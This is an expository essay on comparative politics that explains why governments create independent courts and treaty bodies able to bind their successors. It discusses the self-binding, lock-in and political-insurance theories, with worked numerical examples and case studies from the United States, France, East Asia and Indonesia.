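# Why Rulers Create Courts and Treaty Bodies That Can Bind Their Successors

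## Why a government would create a body that can overrule it

Judicial review is the power of judges to set aside a law or government act that conflicts with the constitution. In the United States every court has this power. A trial judge can refuse to apply an act of Congress, and the Supreme Court has the last word on appeal. Most countries that have adopted judicial review in recent decades reserve it for a single specialised constitutional court, a model that the jurist Hans Kelsen designed for Austria and that Germany and Italy later adopted. Ginsburg (2002), in *Economic Analysis and the Design of Constitutional Courts*, counted sixty-six systems of judicial review set up or revived since 1980, forty-seven of which relied on a designated body of this kind. Governments have also accepted judges from outside the state. A treaty body, in the broad sense, is any international court, commission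 or committee that judges whether states keep a treaty. For example, the dispute panels of the World Trade Organization can find that a member's tariff breaks trade rules its government signed.

Courts and treaty bodies usually take power from the people who create them, the politicians who draft constitutions and the ministers who sign treaties. One common justification for judicial review is that citizens need protection from politicians who break the founding bargain. Ginsburg objects that citizens are badly placed to supervise the drafting, so the drafters can serve their own interests. An explanation therefore has to show how a court benefits the drafters.

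A court cannot restrain a government that can fire its judges or cut off its funding, so its power depends largely on how independent the judges are. De jure independence is judges' freedom from political control as written in law, and de facto independence is that freedom in practice. Judges' pay shows how the two can differ. The US Constitution forbids Congress to cut a federal judge's salary, but the political scientist Whittington points out in *Legislative sanctions and the strategic environment of judicial review* (2003) that Congress can let inflation erode it. Congress can also impeach judges, add new seats to a court or change which cases it hears.

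Whether such a body can bind later governments also depends largely on entrenchment, which means making a rule or institution harder to change than ordinary law. In Sweden, two successive parliaments must pass a constitutional amendment, according to the political theorist Elster in *Ulises revisitado*, an essay on constitutions as restraints. Where entrenchment is weak, a court's rulings against the government do not last. Elster notes that when India's Supreme Court struck down laws, parliament regularly responded by amending the constitution. Even the strictest form of entrenchment has gaps. Article 79 of Germany's constitution bars amendments to certain fundamental articles, but Sánchez-Cuenca (1997), in *Institutional commitments and democracy*, argues that a legislature could amend Article 79 itself.

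### Binding oneself and binding others

An old answer compares a constitution to the ropes that held Ulysses to the mast. Spinoza, in a passage that Elster's *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) discusses, observed that kings tell their judges to ignore even a royal command if it breaks established law, much as Ulysses told his crew to leave him tied up however much he begged. This self-binding, or precommitment, means limiting one's own future choices, usually to make a promise believable. Applied to a country, the idea is that people foresee their own moments of panic or greed and take precautions while they are calm.

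Elster had used the Ulysses comparison in earlier work but came to think he had taken it too seriously, partly because of a remark by the Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip that in politics people never try to bind themselves, only others. Elster finds this too strong but nearer the truth than the Ulysses story. In his example, 51 per cent of a constituent assembly favours strong property rights and fears that the public will soon turn against them. The majority writes those rights into the constitution and requires 67 per cent to remove them. It gives up nothing it wanted, while binding the present minority and whoever wins later. A real example is France's constitution of 1791, which barred the king from moving troops within about 59 kilometres of the legislature without its permission. The king had no part in writing the rule.

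Binding successors, or lock-in, means using present power to limit what later governments, especially rivals, can do. It differs from self-binding, in which a rule stops the government that made it from doing something it will later want to do. Sánchez-Cuenca imagines a devout government that puts a ban on Sunday trading in the constitution. That government never wanted shops to open on Sundays, so the ban restricts shopkeepers and the next government but not the government that wrote it. Another government adds a constitutional ban on subsidies to public enterprises. This ban does restrict the government that wrote it, because ministers would be tempted to rescue a failing firm. The firms' managers know this, and the ban is meant to convince them that no rescue is coming.

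In actual cases, it is harder to tell whether a government meant to bind itself or its successors. Elster's example of true self-binding is Hungary's parliament of 1989–90, which created a powerful constitutional court that could strike down parliament's own laws. But free elections were only months away when the court came into being, so later parliaments would pass most of the laws at risk. The same court can serve both aims, and one cannot tell from its statute which its founders had in mind. Their expectations about their own future in office are better evidence.

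*Parchment and Politics* (Levinson 2011) argues that lock-in works only if the people who receive power continue to share the preferences of those who gave it, and keep it longer than the givers would have. Neither condition is easy to guarantee. Levinson notes that scholars have interpreted the World Trade Organization and the International Criminal Court as ways to place free trade and human rights with officials whom voters cannot easily reach. Sánchez-Cuenca adds that giving a delegate more freedom makes a government's commitment more believable, but also makes the delegate more likely to use that freedom against the government.

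### Judges who keep old bargains alive

The best-known account of how lawmakers benefit from judges they do not control is Landes and Posner's *The Independent Judiciary in an Interest-Group Perspective* (1975). Its premise is that legislatures sell laws to interest groups in exchange for votes, campaign money, promises of later favours and sometimes bribes. An industry that buys protection from competitors wants it to last for years, but no contract stops the next legislature from going back on the deal.

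Suppose the dairy industry persuades Congress to put a heavy tax on margarine, and a year later the margarine makers offer Congress something better. Repeal would be slow, because a bill has to get through committees and two chambers. But if judges did whatever the sitting Congress liked, they could undo the tax without a repeal, by refusing to enforce it or by reading every gap in the statute in the margarine makers' favour. Independent judges would keep applying the tax as the old Congress meant it. The dairy industry can foresee this, so it will pay more for the law.

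Landes and Posner calculate how much more a law is worth to its buyer when judges are independent. Suppose a law brings its buyer the same profit in every legislative term. With obedient judges, the buyer can count on only one term's profit. With independent judges the profit can continue, but in each term there is some chance that the judges will nullify the law. If that chance is 20 per cent and the interest rate is 10 per cent, the first term is worth 0.8 of a certain profit, and every later term is worth 0.8/1.1, or about 0.73, of the one before it: 0.8, 0.58, 0.42 and so on. The total passes 2.8 by the tenth term and levels off a little above 2.9, so the buyer will pay nearly three times as much as for a law good for one term only. The advantage disappears only when the chance of nullification reaches 45 to 50 per cent a term. A legislature can therefore lose many cases in court and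 still benefit from having independent judges.

This counts as self-binding because Congress is selling a promise and has to make it believable. It is an impure case because the promise may be broken by new members who never made it. It differs from lock-in because the members who sell the promise benefit now, whether or not they expect to lose the next election.

The theory explains why judges are independent, but not why they can strike down laws. Landes and Posner give the example of England, where judges are independent but do not overturn acts of Parliament. They also observe that American judges tend to have shorter terms and face election more often in state courts than in federal courts, and even more so in local courts. They argue that people and businesses can leave a town more easily than a country, so a town council has little lasting protection to sell and little use for judges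 who would preserve it. The pattern fits this explanation, but it is weak evidence because federal and local courts differ in many other ways.

The theory's obvious weak point is repeal. If the margarine makers can pay for lax enforcement, they can also pay for a repealing act, and independent judges will apply that act just as faithfully. Ginsburg grants that courts can hold administrative agencies to the original deal but denies that courts alone can stop a later legislature from undoing it, particularly since that legislature controls the judges' budget. Boudreaux and Pritchard (1994), in *Reassessing the role of the independent judiciary in enforcing interest-group bargains*, add that the theory overlooks a collective-action problem, since durable deals may benefit the legislature as a whole without giving any one member a motive to defend the courts.

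Landes and Posner argue that laws last because legislative procedure makes repeal slow and independent judges stop the legislature from getting the same result without repealing the law. This is persuasive for the United States, with its two chambers and its filibuster, but much less so for a country where one disciplined party controls a single chamber and can repeal what it likes. Constitutional rulings are harder to overturn. Whittington observes that Congress can reverse a court's reading of a statute fairly easily but can seldom muster the support for a constitutional amendment. Judges are thus best able to protect bargains written into the constitution.

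### Reasons that need no fear of defeat

Politicians can also find judges useful when they have no promise to keep and don't expect to lose. *The Nonmajoritarian Difficulty* (Graber, 1993) examines questions that divide a governing party. Slavery in the western territories divided the Democrats of the 1850s, and their leaders preferred that someone else decide the question. The Compromise of 1850 and the Kansas-Nebraska Act of 1854 allowed appeals to the Supreme Court in disputes over title to slaves, however little money was at stake, and one senator complained that Congress had passed a lawsuit instead of a law. James Buchanan said in his 1857 inaugural address that the matter was one for judges and promised to accept their answer, which he had already learned in private. Days later, in *Dred Scott v. Sandford*, the Court ruled that Congress could not keep slavery out of the territories.

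Graber finds similar manoeuvres in the Sherman Antitrust Act of 1890, which Congress worded so vaguely that judges had to decide how far it reached, and in the efforts of many politicians to keep abortion in the courts after *Roe v. Wade*. Politicians benefit because activists put their energy into litigation instead of unseating incumbents. Party leaders can also deplore a ruling to the people who lost, then assure the winners that they would never interfere with an independent court. The tactic does not always work, and *Dred Scott* did not settle the conflict over slavery. Because Graber's politicians already had a court, their behaviour shows why a government might leave decisions to judges and not interfere afterwards, but it explains much less about why anyone would create a court.

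A government may want judges to do more than provide political cover. Whittington (2005), in *Interpose Your Friendly Hand*, argues that leaders who expect to stay in office tolerate an active court because sympathetic judges can remove obstacles the leaders cannot remove themselves. In a federal country, the obstacle is often a state government controlled by the opposition. The US Supreme Court has struck down state and local policies in well over 1,100 cases and federal policies in just over 150. When Maryland tried to tax the Bank of the United States, the Court voided the tax in *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819), and President Monroe's administration quickly endorsed the ruling.

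Sometimes legislators block a change the government wants. By 1960 many American electoral districts gave rural voters far more weight than urban ones, and the legislators who owed their seats to those districts did not want to redraw them. The Kennedy administration urged the Supreme Court to intervene, and it did in *Baker v. Carr* (1962). John F. Kennedy remarked privately that the legislatures would never reform themselves. The obstacle may also be the governing party's own allies. In 1894 President Grover Cleveland accepted an income tax he disliked in exchange for Populist votes for tariff reform, and a year later the Court struck the tax down.

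Whittington says that a few selected cases cannot show how much of the Court's activity fits this pattern. The argument also requires judges who already lean the government's way. It should explain less outside countries like the United States, because a united party in power in a country without state governments or a strong second chamber faces few obstacles that judges could remove.

Other explanations hold that rulers create these bodies because they fear losing power. Ginsburg's insurance theory is that parties create or respect independent courts because they may lose office and want protection when they do. Ran Hirschl's theory of hegemonic preservation is that elites losing their hold on elections move power to courts they expect to share their views. Andrew Moravcsik similarly argues that new democracies join human-rights treaties to guard against a return to dictatorship. The three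 theories differ over whom the founders fear, and therefore over which judges they should want. A party that may lose office needs judges who will be fair to whoever is out of office, while a declining elite needs judges who agree with it. A new democracy worried about a coup may prefer judges whom no future ruler at home can dismiss. The theories also differ over timing, because a party unsure of the next election has different reasons to act from an elite that expects to decline. Each theory also has to explain why successors would leave the court or treaty in place.

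## Courts as insurance for parties that expect to lose

Obedient judges help a governing party by upholding its laws and ruling against its opponents. Ramseyer (1994), in *The Puzzling (In)Dependence of Courts*, asked why some governing parties nevertheless let judges rule independently. In Ginsburg's summary, politicians do so when they expect elections to continue and expect to lose them. Otherwise they prefer judges they can control.

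A party that expects to lose power to its rivals has a reason to want judges whom those rivals cannot command, because such judges can protect it in opposition. Rulers who have abolished elections, and parties that are sure of winning every election, do not expect to need that protection, so for them such judges are only a hindrance.

American parties alternate in office, while Japan's Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) governed from 1955 into the 2000s with only a short break in 1993–94. *When are Judges and Bureaucrats Left Independent* (Rasmusen and Ramseyer 2001) uses alternation between parties to explain why the two countries treated judges differently. However, *Predicting Court Outcomes through Political Preferences* (Ramseyer 2008) describes Japan's Supreme Court justices as about as independent as their American counterparts, and its lower-court judges as not independent.

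The LDP's loss of power in 1993 fits the theory less well. The party had just learned that it could lose, which should have made independent judges more attractive, yet Ramseyer and Rasmusen found that the courts stayed under tight control. They see a different benefit in Japan's "managed judges," whose uniform and predictable rulings let people settle disputes with far fewer lawyers than Americans need. The LDP also returned to government within about a year, perhaps too soon for expectations to change.

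At a roundtable published as *Judicial Review in New Democracies* (Ginsburg, Yeh and colleagues, 2008), Narufumi Kadomatsu, a law professor at Kobe University, doubted that Japanese politicians thought of courts as insurance. By then Japan's Supreme Court had struck down statutes in only eight decisions. When it held part of the postal law unconstitutional in 2002, the *Asahi Shimbun*, a major newspaper, did not put the ruling on its front page. Politicians have little reason to design a court carefully if they see so little at stake in its rulings.

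### The price of a court and the price of defeat

Ginsburg applied Ramseyer's argument to the writing of constitutions, where repeal is less of a threat because constitutions are costly to amend. The drafters first choose the institutions and then fight an election under them. They adopt judicial review if

*P* × *L* > *C*

where *P* is the chance that they lose, *L* is what losing would cost them on average, and *C* is the premium, meaning what an independent court costs a government while it is in power, chiefly the decisions it loses. A higher risk of defeat makes review more attractive. So does a bench that the drafters expect to be loyal to them, because loyal judges would rule against them less often.

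The insurance comparison is also meant to explain how rivals manage to agree on a constitution. Two people who distrust each other may refuse to sign a contract unless they can insure against its going wrong. Similarly, a party that fears its rivals may reject a constitution under which they could soon govern without limits. A court makes losing an election less dangerous, so parties can accept a constitution that they would otherwise reject.

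A second legislative chamber, proportional representation, an ombudsman or a human-rights commission can also protect minorities. Ginsburg argues that drafters often choose courts because they are cheaper, since a court needs only a few judges while a second chamber needs a whole legislature. Ginsburg calls this "cheap minoritarianism". The protection does not have to be complete, since people buy insurance even though insurers can go bankrupt.

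Low running costs help explain why drafters might prefer a court to a senate, but they do not show that the premium is low. *C* in the inequality is mostly the value of the policies that judges block, which can be very large. Hong Sik Cho, a law professor at Seoul National University, raised a related objection at Ginsburg and colleagues' roundtable. Cho said that power has been divided among rivals many times in history, and that until the modern era something other than judges provided the insurance. A complete theory would have to explain why courts provide it now. Part of Ginsburg's answer is that drafters imitate other countries where they can see that constitutional courts have worked.

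The theory does not require politicians to be risk-averse, as buyers of ordinary insurance usually are. Ginsburg defines a risk-averse party as one that would rather govern for one year with certainty than take a one-in-four chance of governing for four years. Both options average one year in office, so a risk-neutral party would be indifferent between them. But if it takes the gamble, it still has a use for a court, because it has a three-in-four chance of spending those four years in opposition.

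The self-binding and insurance theories lead to opposite predictions about dominant parties. If courts are a form of self-binding, a dominant party should need a strong one, because smaller parties fear that it will win and abuse its power, and will want a guarantee before they agree to the constitution. The insurance theory predicts that a dominant party will create a weak court, because it expects to govern and doesn't want to be constrained. Ginsburg finds more support for the insurance prediction. Which prediction holds depends partly on whose consent the party needs. A dominant party that can write the constitution alone has nobody to reassure, but one that needs its rivals' votes may have to offer them a strong court even if it is confident of winning.

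Ginsburg also argues that insurance explains better than self-binding why judicial review has spread alongside democracy. A court insures parties against losing competitive elections, a risk that autocrats do not face. It is less clear why democratisation should increase the demand for self-binding.

### How bad losing would be

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an independent court leaves a party 4 units worse off if it wins the next election. If the party loses, it will be 10 units worse off without the court but only 5 with it. With a chance *p* of losing, the expected premium is 4 × (1 − *p*) and the expected saving is 5 × *p*. The court is worth having if *p* exceeds 4/9, or about 44 per cent.

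If the winners are likely to jail their predecessors, the harm from losing might be 30 instead. The court still prevents half of that harm, now 15, so the threshold falls to 4/19, or about 21 per cent. A party with a 30 per cent chance of defeat would therefore refuse the court in the mild case and want it in the harsh one.

In the example, the party bears the premium of 4 units only when it wins, since a party in opposition has no government policies for judges to block. If it bore the premium whether it won or lost, the thresholds would rise to 80 per cent and about 27 per cent, and the severity of losing would matter even more.

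Epperly and Zeng (2025), in the supplement to *The Demand for Insurance*, make the severity of punishment after losing office central to the theory. They object that earlier research measured the demand for insurance only by how likely leaders were to lose office. In their model, a leader can stay in office (valued at 1), leave unpunished (valued at *u*, between 0 and 1), or leave and be punished, for example by prison, exile or death (valued at 0). The leader loses office with probability *l* and, having lost it, is punished with probability *r*. An independent court reduces the risk of punishment from *r* to *kr*, where *k* is less than 1, but lowers the leader's payoff by *c* whether or not the leader ever needs it.

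Demand for insurance is *l* × *r*, the chance of losing office and then suffering for it. The court raises the chance of a safe retirement by *lr*(1 − *k*), and each of those retirements is worth *u*, so an independent court pays when

*l* × *r* > *c* / ((1 − *k*) × *u*)

Suppose a safe retirement is worth 0.6, the court halves the risk of punishment, and its drawbacks amount to 0.06. The threshold is 0.06 / (0.5 × 0.6), or 0.2. A leader with an even chance of losing but only a 20 per cent risk of punishment afterwards has a demand of 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.1, and should do without the court. A leader with a 30 per cent chance of losing and an 80 per cent risk of punishment has a demand of 0.3 × 0.8, or 0.24, and should want the court despite being more likely to stay in office.

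Multiplying the two numbers assumes that politicians give them equal weight, which people do not always do. Epperly and Zeng cite experiments in which people bought less insurance against unlikely but severe losses than against likely but milder ones. Politicians who think the same way will neglect a small chance of disaster. Epperly and Zeng therefore also tried measures that give more weight to the likelihood of defeat. A later section covers statistical studies of whether independence in fact follows demand.

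The model covers only punishment, but parties that lose office face other risks too. Dixon and Ginsburg (2017), in *The Forms and Limits of Constitutions as Political Insurance*, distinguish three risks. The winners may shut the losers out of politics, for example by rigging the next election. They may reverse the losers' policies, such as those on market regulation or religious law. They may also prosecute former leaders in revenge.

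Each risk calls for different judicial powers. A party that fears exclusion needs judges who can hear election disputes and decide whether the government may ban a party. A party that fears its policies will be reversed needs judges who can strike down statutes, and a constitution that protects those policies. A former president who fears prison needs fair criminal courts and perhaps a constitutional ban on retroactive charges. Dramanda (2025), in *Refining Political Insurance*, notes that the theory groups protection from exclusion with protection from prosecution, because a government can use the criminal law to drive its rivals out of politics.

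### Where the protection lies in a court's design

A party that expects to be in opposition has to be able to bring a case. In some countries only the government and a few other high officials can do so. Austria's court of 1920 heard cases only from the federal and state governments. Other countries let a minority of legislators sue, or let ordinary judges refer questions from their cases. Germany and South Korea also accept complaints directly from citizens, and when Ginsburg wrote in 2002, Hungary's court accepted them even from foreigners. Parties that expect to lose should want wide access, because it lets them sue and lets sympathetic campaign groups watch the government for them.

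Wide access brings in many weak cases. Germans had sent their constitutional court more than 80,000 complaints by the time Ginsburg wrote, but only 2.25 per cent of those filed up to 1991 succeeded. In France, where only politicians could bring cases, the Constitutional Council found fault with 52.1 per cent of the laws referred to it between 1981 and 1992. Ginsburg attributes the gap partly to politicians learning from repeated suits which cases they can win. French governments also had less to lose from a ruling against them, because the Council reviewed bills before they took effect and parliament could repair them.

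The protection also depends on when judges can review a law. If they can do so only before it takes effect, a party that later loses power cannot challenge how its rivals apply existing laws. Ginsburg therefore expects parties that fear defeat to want courts that can review both statutes in the abstract and their effects in actual cases.

How judges are appointed matters at least as much. A party that expects to lose should avoid any method that lets the winner choose all the judges. Ginsburg argues that the insurance loses its appeal if a president can appoint the whole court. One alternative requires two institutions to agree, as when the US president nominates a justice and the Senate confirms. Germany requires a two-thirds vote in its legislature, so its main parties came to share out the seats. Italy's method, which Bulgaria, South Korea and Mongolia copied, lets three institutions each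 fill a third of the seats.

When the president, the legislature and the supreme court each name three of a court's nine judges, the losing party is protected only if different parties control those institutions. A party that wins both the presidency and the legislature names six of the nine, so the method is weakest after a landslide, when the losing party most needs protection.

Long terms make judges less dependent on the government of the day, while renewable terms let the government threaten not to reappoint them. Written rules offer limited protection, though, and a party that relies on them may find that its successor can get around them. *Judges and Politicians*, a survey of theories about the origins of judicial independence, notes that Latin American governments regularly coerced supreme court justices into siding with them or resigning, regardless of constitutional guarantees of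 tenure.

### France and Eastern Europe

France's constitution of 1958 was largely the work of Charles de Gaulle, who was confident of his popularity and distrusted parties and parliament. It created the Constitutional Council, which could review bills only before they became law and only at the request of a few high officials. Citizens and opposition deputies could not bring cases. Ginsburg regards the Council as the kind of court a confident leader builds.

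The insurance theory explains why the Council was weak but not why it was created. The inequality implies that a leader who expects to stay in power should have no use for review. De Gaulle wanted the Council to check parliament, which had brought down one government after another under the previous constitution. His aim was to strengthen the executive, not to protect himself in case he lost.

The 1974 reform fits the theory better. President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing led a small party at the head of a coalition and could not count on staying in office. He proposed letting a minority of legislators send bills to the Council, which would guarantee his side access if it went into opposition. Opposition deputies were soon routinely using the new right to continue arguments in the Council that they had lost in parliament. Giscard lost the presidency in 1981.

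Ginsburg finds a similar contrast in Eastern Europe after 1989. In Bulgaria and Romania, communist parties survived largely intact and wrote new constitutions quickly, and ordinary citizens got little or no access to the constitutional courts. In Hungary, where the communists were discredited and the new parties were scattered, anyone could petition the court.

Ginsburg's own figures make the Bulgarian half of this contrast less convincing. He measures a party's dominance by its lead over the runner-up, as a share of seats, in the first election under the new constitution. Romania's largest party led by 59 points, as the theory would suggest. But the leads in Bulgaria and Hungary were almost the same, at 17 and 18 points, and the two countries built very different courts. The courts may differ because drafters acted on their expectations and Bulgaria's former communists expected to do better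 than they did, but a seat count taken after the election cannot confirm this.

### Taiwan, South Korea and Mongolia

Ginsburg (2003) tested the theory in a book on three Asian courts. Taiwan's court is especially useful because the drafters changed their plan as the balance of power changed. Taiwan's constitution dates from the 1940s, when the Kuomintang (KMT), Chiang Kai-shek's nationalist party, still governed mainland China. While the KMT was negotiating with the Communists and other parties, the plan was for a fairly powerful court on the American model, open to citizens. The Communists then withdrew, leaving the KMT in control, and the 1947 constitution created a more limited body. The president appointed its members, the Grand Justices, to renewable nine-year terms with the approval of another branch of government. Ginsburg observes in *Constitutional Courts in East Asia* that this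 arrangement suited a leader who was certain to be president.

After Taiwan's Grand Justices tried to restrain the government, the legislature in the late 1950s raised the majority they needed for a constitutional ruling and restricted their rulings to the text of the constitution. In 1960 the justices ruled that the executive should stop administering the courts, and the executive ignored the ruling for twenty years.

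The justices' position improved as the KMT's hold on power weakened. From the mid-1980s the party still expected to win elections but could no longer be sure of it. Constitutional amendments later staggered the justices' appointments and ended renewable terms, so the government could no longer threaten a justice with non-renewal. The power to declare a party unconstitutional passed from a committee of the executive to the justices. This greatly benefited the main opposition party, which the committee had been preparing to punish for supporting Taiwan's independence.

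Insurance does not explain every bold ruling, however. In 1990 Taiwan's justices forced the retirement of national assembly members whom voters on the mainland had elected in 1948 and who had blocked reform ever since. Ginsburg thinks the justices were mostly siding with a rising faction of the KMT against a declining one.

In South Korea, three factions with roughly equal support negotiated the 1987 constitution behind closed doors, and none could predict who would win the next election. The insurance theory most clearly predicts a strong court under these conditions, and the drafters created one. The president, the legislature and the supreme court each name three of the constitutional court's nine judges, and citizens can file complaints with the constitutional court directly. The drafters also limited presidents to a single term. The three faction leaders, Roh Tae-woo, Kim Young-sam and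 Kim Dae-jung, each eventually became president.

The length of judges' terms fits the insurance theory less well. A drafter who cared only about insurance would have chosen a single long term, but South Korea's judges serve six years and can be reappointed, which leaves them open to pressure near the end of a term. Ginsburg concedes that term lengths in the Asian cases show no clear political pattern.

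South Korea also shows how uncertain the protection of individuals can be. Roh, a former general, had overseen the talks that produced the constitution. Many Koreans believe that Kim Young-sam, who succeeded him as president, had promised not to prosecute Roh or Roh's predecessor, Chun Doo-hwan. Kim later changed course and promoted a special law allowing prosecutions over Chun's 1979 coup and the army's killing of protesters at Kwangju in 1980, although the normal time limit had passed. In Ginsburg's account, the constitutional court found that the law had come too late for the coup but let the Kwangju prosecutions go ahead. Courts convicted Chun and Roh, but a pardon requested by Kim Dae-jung freed them in 1997.

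In Mongolia the former communist party, the Mongolian People's Revolutionary Party (MPRP), dominated politics when the country adopted its constitution in 1992. The new court was unusually weak because parliament could reject its first ruling in a case, and the full court could then insist on the ruling only by a two-thirds vote. A party that expects to control parliament would want such a rule, and Ginsburg counts it as evidence that strong parties build weak courts. But the same constitution let ordinary citizens petition the court directly, which the theory predicts a confident party would refuse, so the design supports the theory only partly at best.

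After the opposition won its first election in 1996, the Mongolian court ruled that members of parliament could not serve in the cabinet. This obstructed the government that had replaced the MPRP, as a party that wanted a court for insurance might hope. But Ginsburg considers the ruling a blunder that used up the court's authority, because it stopped a newly elected majority from forming the government it wanted. Parliament amended the constitution in response, the court struck down the amendments, and the conflict lasted about five years before the court gave way. By then the MPRP was back with an overwhelming majority and could routinely reject the court's first rulings.

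### Indonesia's insurance for a sitting president

Indonesia created its constitutional court in 2001, three years after the fall of the dictator Soeharto. In the election of 1999, 48 parties competed and none won a majority. The largest, Megawati Soekarnoputri's PDIP, took 154 of the 462 elected seats, and Golkar, the party that had kept Soeharto in power, took 120. An assembly chose the president at that time, and a coalition of Islamic parties formed to keep both front-runners out and gave the presidency to Abdurrahman Wahid, whose party had only 51 seats. In 2001, after Wahid quarrelled with his allies and two financial scandals involved his associates, the assembly removed him and Megawati took his place.

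Until then most of the assembly, including the PDIP, had opposed a constitutional court. Dramanda argues that Wahid's removal changed their minds. After the assembly dismissed him, Megawati became president and her party proposed to make dismissal harder. Under the 2001 amendment, the assembly can remove a president only for treason, corruption, other serious offences or no longer being qualified for office, and only after the constitutional court has ruled on the charge. Dramanda points out that the assembly approved the court's part in impeachment before deciding what form the court would take or what other powers it would have. The drafters evidently cared more about protecting the president than about judicial review.

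This protection makes removal harder but not impossible. Even if the court finds a president guilty, the assembly may decline to order removal, so an accused president has two chances to stay in office. The lower house has not sent a case against any president to the court since then, despite corruption allegations involving more than one. The rules may have deterred such attempts, or presidents may have had enough allies in the legislature.

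A South Korean case shows how a clause of this kind can work. In 2004 a hostile legislature impeached President Roh Moo-hyun, who had appeared to campaign for his party in breach of election law. While the case was pending, voters gave that party a majority. The constitutional court then held that Roh had broken the law, but not seriously enough to lose office. According to Ginsburg, this distinction had no clear basis in the text of the constitution. The ruling kept an elected president in office and left the judges with the power to decide how serious an offence must be to justify removal.

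Demand for the Indonesian court did not come from the group the theory predicts, a weakened old elite that fears the next election. Golkar and the military's appointed bloc in the assembly had governed under Soeharto and had reason to fear both further defeats and prosecution, yet they opposed the court. A newly elected party supported it once its leader was president, and she wanted to serve out her term, not to prepare for opposition. Dramanda therefore proposes widening the theory to say that any politician in an unpredictable transition may seek protection.

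This broader version of the theory fits Indonesia but is harder to test, because it no longer predicts which parties will support a court and which will resist. The theory still explains the overall outcome well, though not the positions of individual parties. No party controlled the assembly, and the drafters created a court with broad powers and divided its nine seats equally among the president, the lower house and the supreme court.

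The military bloc eventually changed its position. It reportedly persuaded the assembly's leaders to add a constitutional ban on retroactive prosecution, which could shield officers accused of abuses under Soeharto. If so, the ban was personal insurance of the standard kind, which the court could enforce through review. But the legal scholars Tim Lindsey and Simon Butt think the evidence for this account is too thin.

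Butt also doubts that insurance explains the court at all. According to Dramanda, Butt argues that Indonesian politicians did not understand judicial review well enough to create the court as insurance, that its first judges were second-rate, and that it did not favour its founders, even in the 465 cases arising from the 2004 elections. Dramanda answers that Indonesians had debated judicial review since 1945 and that at least one of the first judges had come from the supreme court.

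Dramanda's argument about the 465 cases is the stronger one. Insurance requires judges who treat the losers fairly, whoever they are, and rulings that consistently favoured the founders would have been evidence of a captured court. But a court founded by idealists would also be expected to rule neutrally. Distinguishing insurance from idealism requires evidence about motives, such as when the PDIP changed its mind.

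A party that creates a court as insurance against losing may win instead, and it then controls the government that could weaken or abolish the court. Ginsburg argues that attacking a court harms the attacker, and gives the example of Boris Yeltsin, whose reputation abroad suffered when he got rid of Russia's first constitutional court. But the same example shows that the risk of such harm doesn't always protect a court.

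## Why a party that wins goes on obeying the court

When drafters weigh the limits a constitutional court would place on them against what they could lose after an election defeat, they assume that the court will still work once they are out of power. But the winner will then control the police and the budget. If it ignores the court, the drafters will have accepted those limits without getting protection in return, and they will have no remedy like that of a policyholder, who can sue an insurer that refuses to pay.

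Adding another body to enforce the court's rulings would not help, since someone would then have to make the government obey that body. Levinson traces the difficulty to Thomas Hobbes, who argued in 1651 that anyone bound only to himself is not bound at all. Two firms that sign a contract can rely on the state to enforce it, but no higher state exists to enforce a constitution.

In *When the Devil Turns …*, Stephenson (2003) argues that competing parties use an independent court to restrain each other. A government obeys rulings it dislikes because it expects to be in opposition one day and will want its rivals to obey the court then. If it disobeys now, they will have no reason to obey later. In Levinson's example, Democrats who control the US government accept a judicial check on their power to suppress Republican speech, on the unspoken understanding that Republicans will accept the same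 check later.

The parties could promise not to persecute each other without involving judges, but they would often disagree about whether someone had broken the promise. When a government prosecutes an opposition leader for fraud, its supporters may see ordinary law enforcement where the opposition sees revenge. A court's ruling gives both sides the same answer. Levinson, citing Stephenson, sees this shared understanding of what counts as a violation as judicial review's main contribution. The judges do not need force of their own if everyone can see that a party that defies them has broken the promise.

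Stephenson used a simple formal model to work out when a party that wins elections will keep obeying the court. Elections must be competitive enough and the court's rulings moderate enough. The parties must also dislike risk enough and care enough about the future.

### A game with invented numbers

The following game illustrates how these conditions depend on one another. Two parties compete in an election every term. If nobody obeys the court, the governing party gets 10 and the opposition gets −10. If both parties obey it, the governing party gets 6 and the opposition −2. Obeying therefore lowers the governing party's payoff by 4 this term, while the court's protection raises the opposition's by 8.

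Suppose the party now in office wins each later election with probability *p*. If it obeys today, the arrangement continues. If it disobeys, the arrangement ends for good and every later government ignores the court too. In each later term the court would have saved the party 8 if it was in opposition and cost it 4 if it was in power, so on average the court is worth

8(1 − *p*) − 4*p*

per later term. At even odds this comes to 2. That is less than the 4 the party gives up by obeying today, but it recurs every term.

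Whether the later gains are enough depends on the party's discount factor, which is the weight it gives to the next term compared with this one. With a discount factor of 0.8, a gain of 10 next term counts as 8 now, and the same gain a term later counts as 6.4. If *d* is the discount factor, a gain of 1 in every later term adds up to *d*/(1 − *d*), so the party obeys when

*d*/(1 − *d*) × [8(1 − *p*) − 4*p*] ≥ 4

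If the governing party has an even chance of winning each later election, it will obey the court only if its discount factor is at least 2/3. With four-year terms, that means discounting the future by no more than about 10 per cent a year. If its chance of winning is 60 per cent, the court is worth only 0.8 per term to the party, and the discount factor must be at least 5/6, which means discounting by no more than about 4.5 per cent a year. Once the chance of winning reaches two-thirds, the court is worth nothing to the party, which will not obey however patient it is.

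The stronger party is therefore the one that breaks the arrangement. If it wins 60 per cent of elections, its rival wins 40 per cent and would obey in office with a discount factor as low as 5/9. When both have a discount factor of 0.7, the weaker party would like to keep the bargain but the stronger one would not. The Kuomintang fits this pattern, since it ignored the 1960 ruling by Taiwan's justices for twenty years and had no reason to fear an election for most of that time.

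The game also assumes a severe punishment. The threat is believable, because once each party expects the other to ignore the court, neither gains by obeying. But real parties may make up, and the sooner they do, the less a party loses by attacking the court. If they went back to obeying after two terms, a government with even odds would gain 4 by disobeying and lose 2 in each of those terms. Since later losses count for less, it would always disobey. A breakdown lasting three terms would deter only a party with a discount factor above about 0.81.

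### Moderate judges and cautious parties

The game also shows why rulings have to be moderate. Suppose the judges block more of the government's programme, so that the governing party gets 3 instead of 6, without protecting the opposition any better. Obeying now means giving up 7 a term, and at even odds the party obeys only if its discount factor exceeds 0.93. If obeying means giving up 8, even the most patient party disobeys.

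Levinson observes that American justices have generally avoided subjects on which elected officials feel strongly, such as war and economic regulation, or have ruled on them very cautiously. This helps the Court survive, but it also makes officials' obedience weaker evidence that the Court constrains them, since they may comply only because its rulings require little of them.

A winning party also has little reason to obey judges who protect only its opponents, because their rulings hurt it in office and it can expect no help from them in opposition. The Federalists tried to entrench themselves in the American judiciary as they left office in 1801. Thomas Jefferson, the new president, complained that they had retreated into it as a stronghold. His party in Congress repealed the Judiciary Act of 1801 and began impeaching Federalist judges, and the Supreme Court became politically docile.

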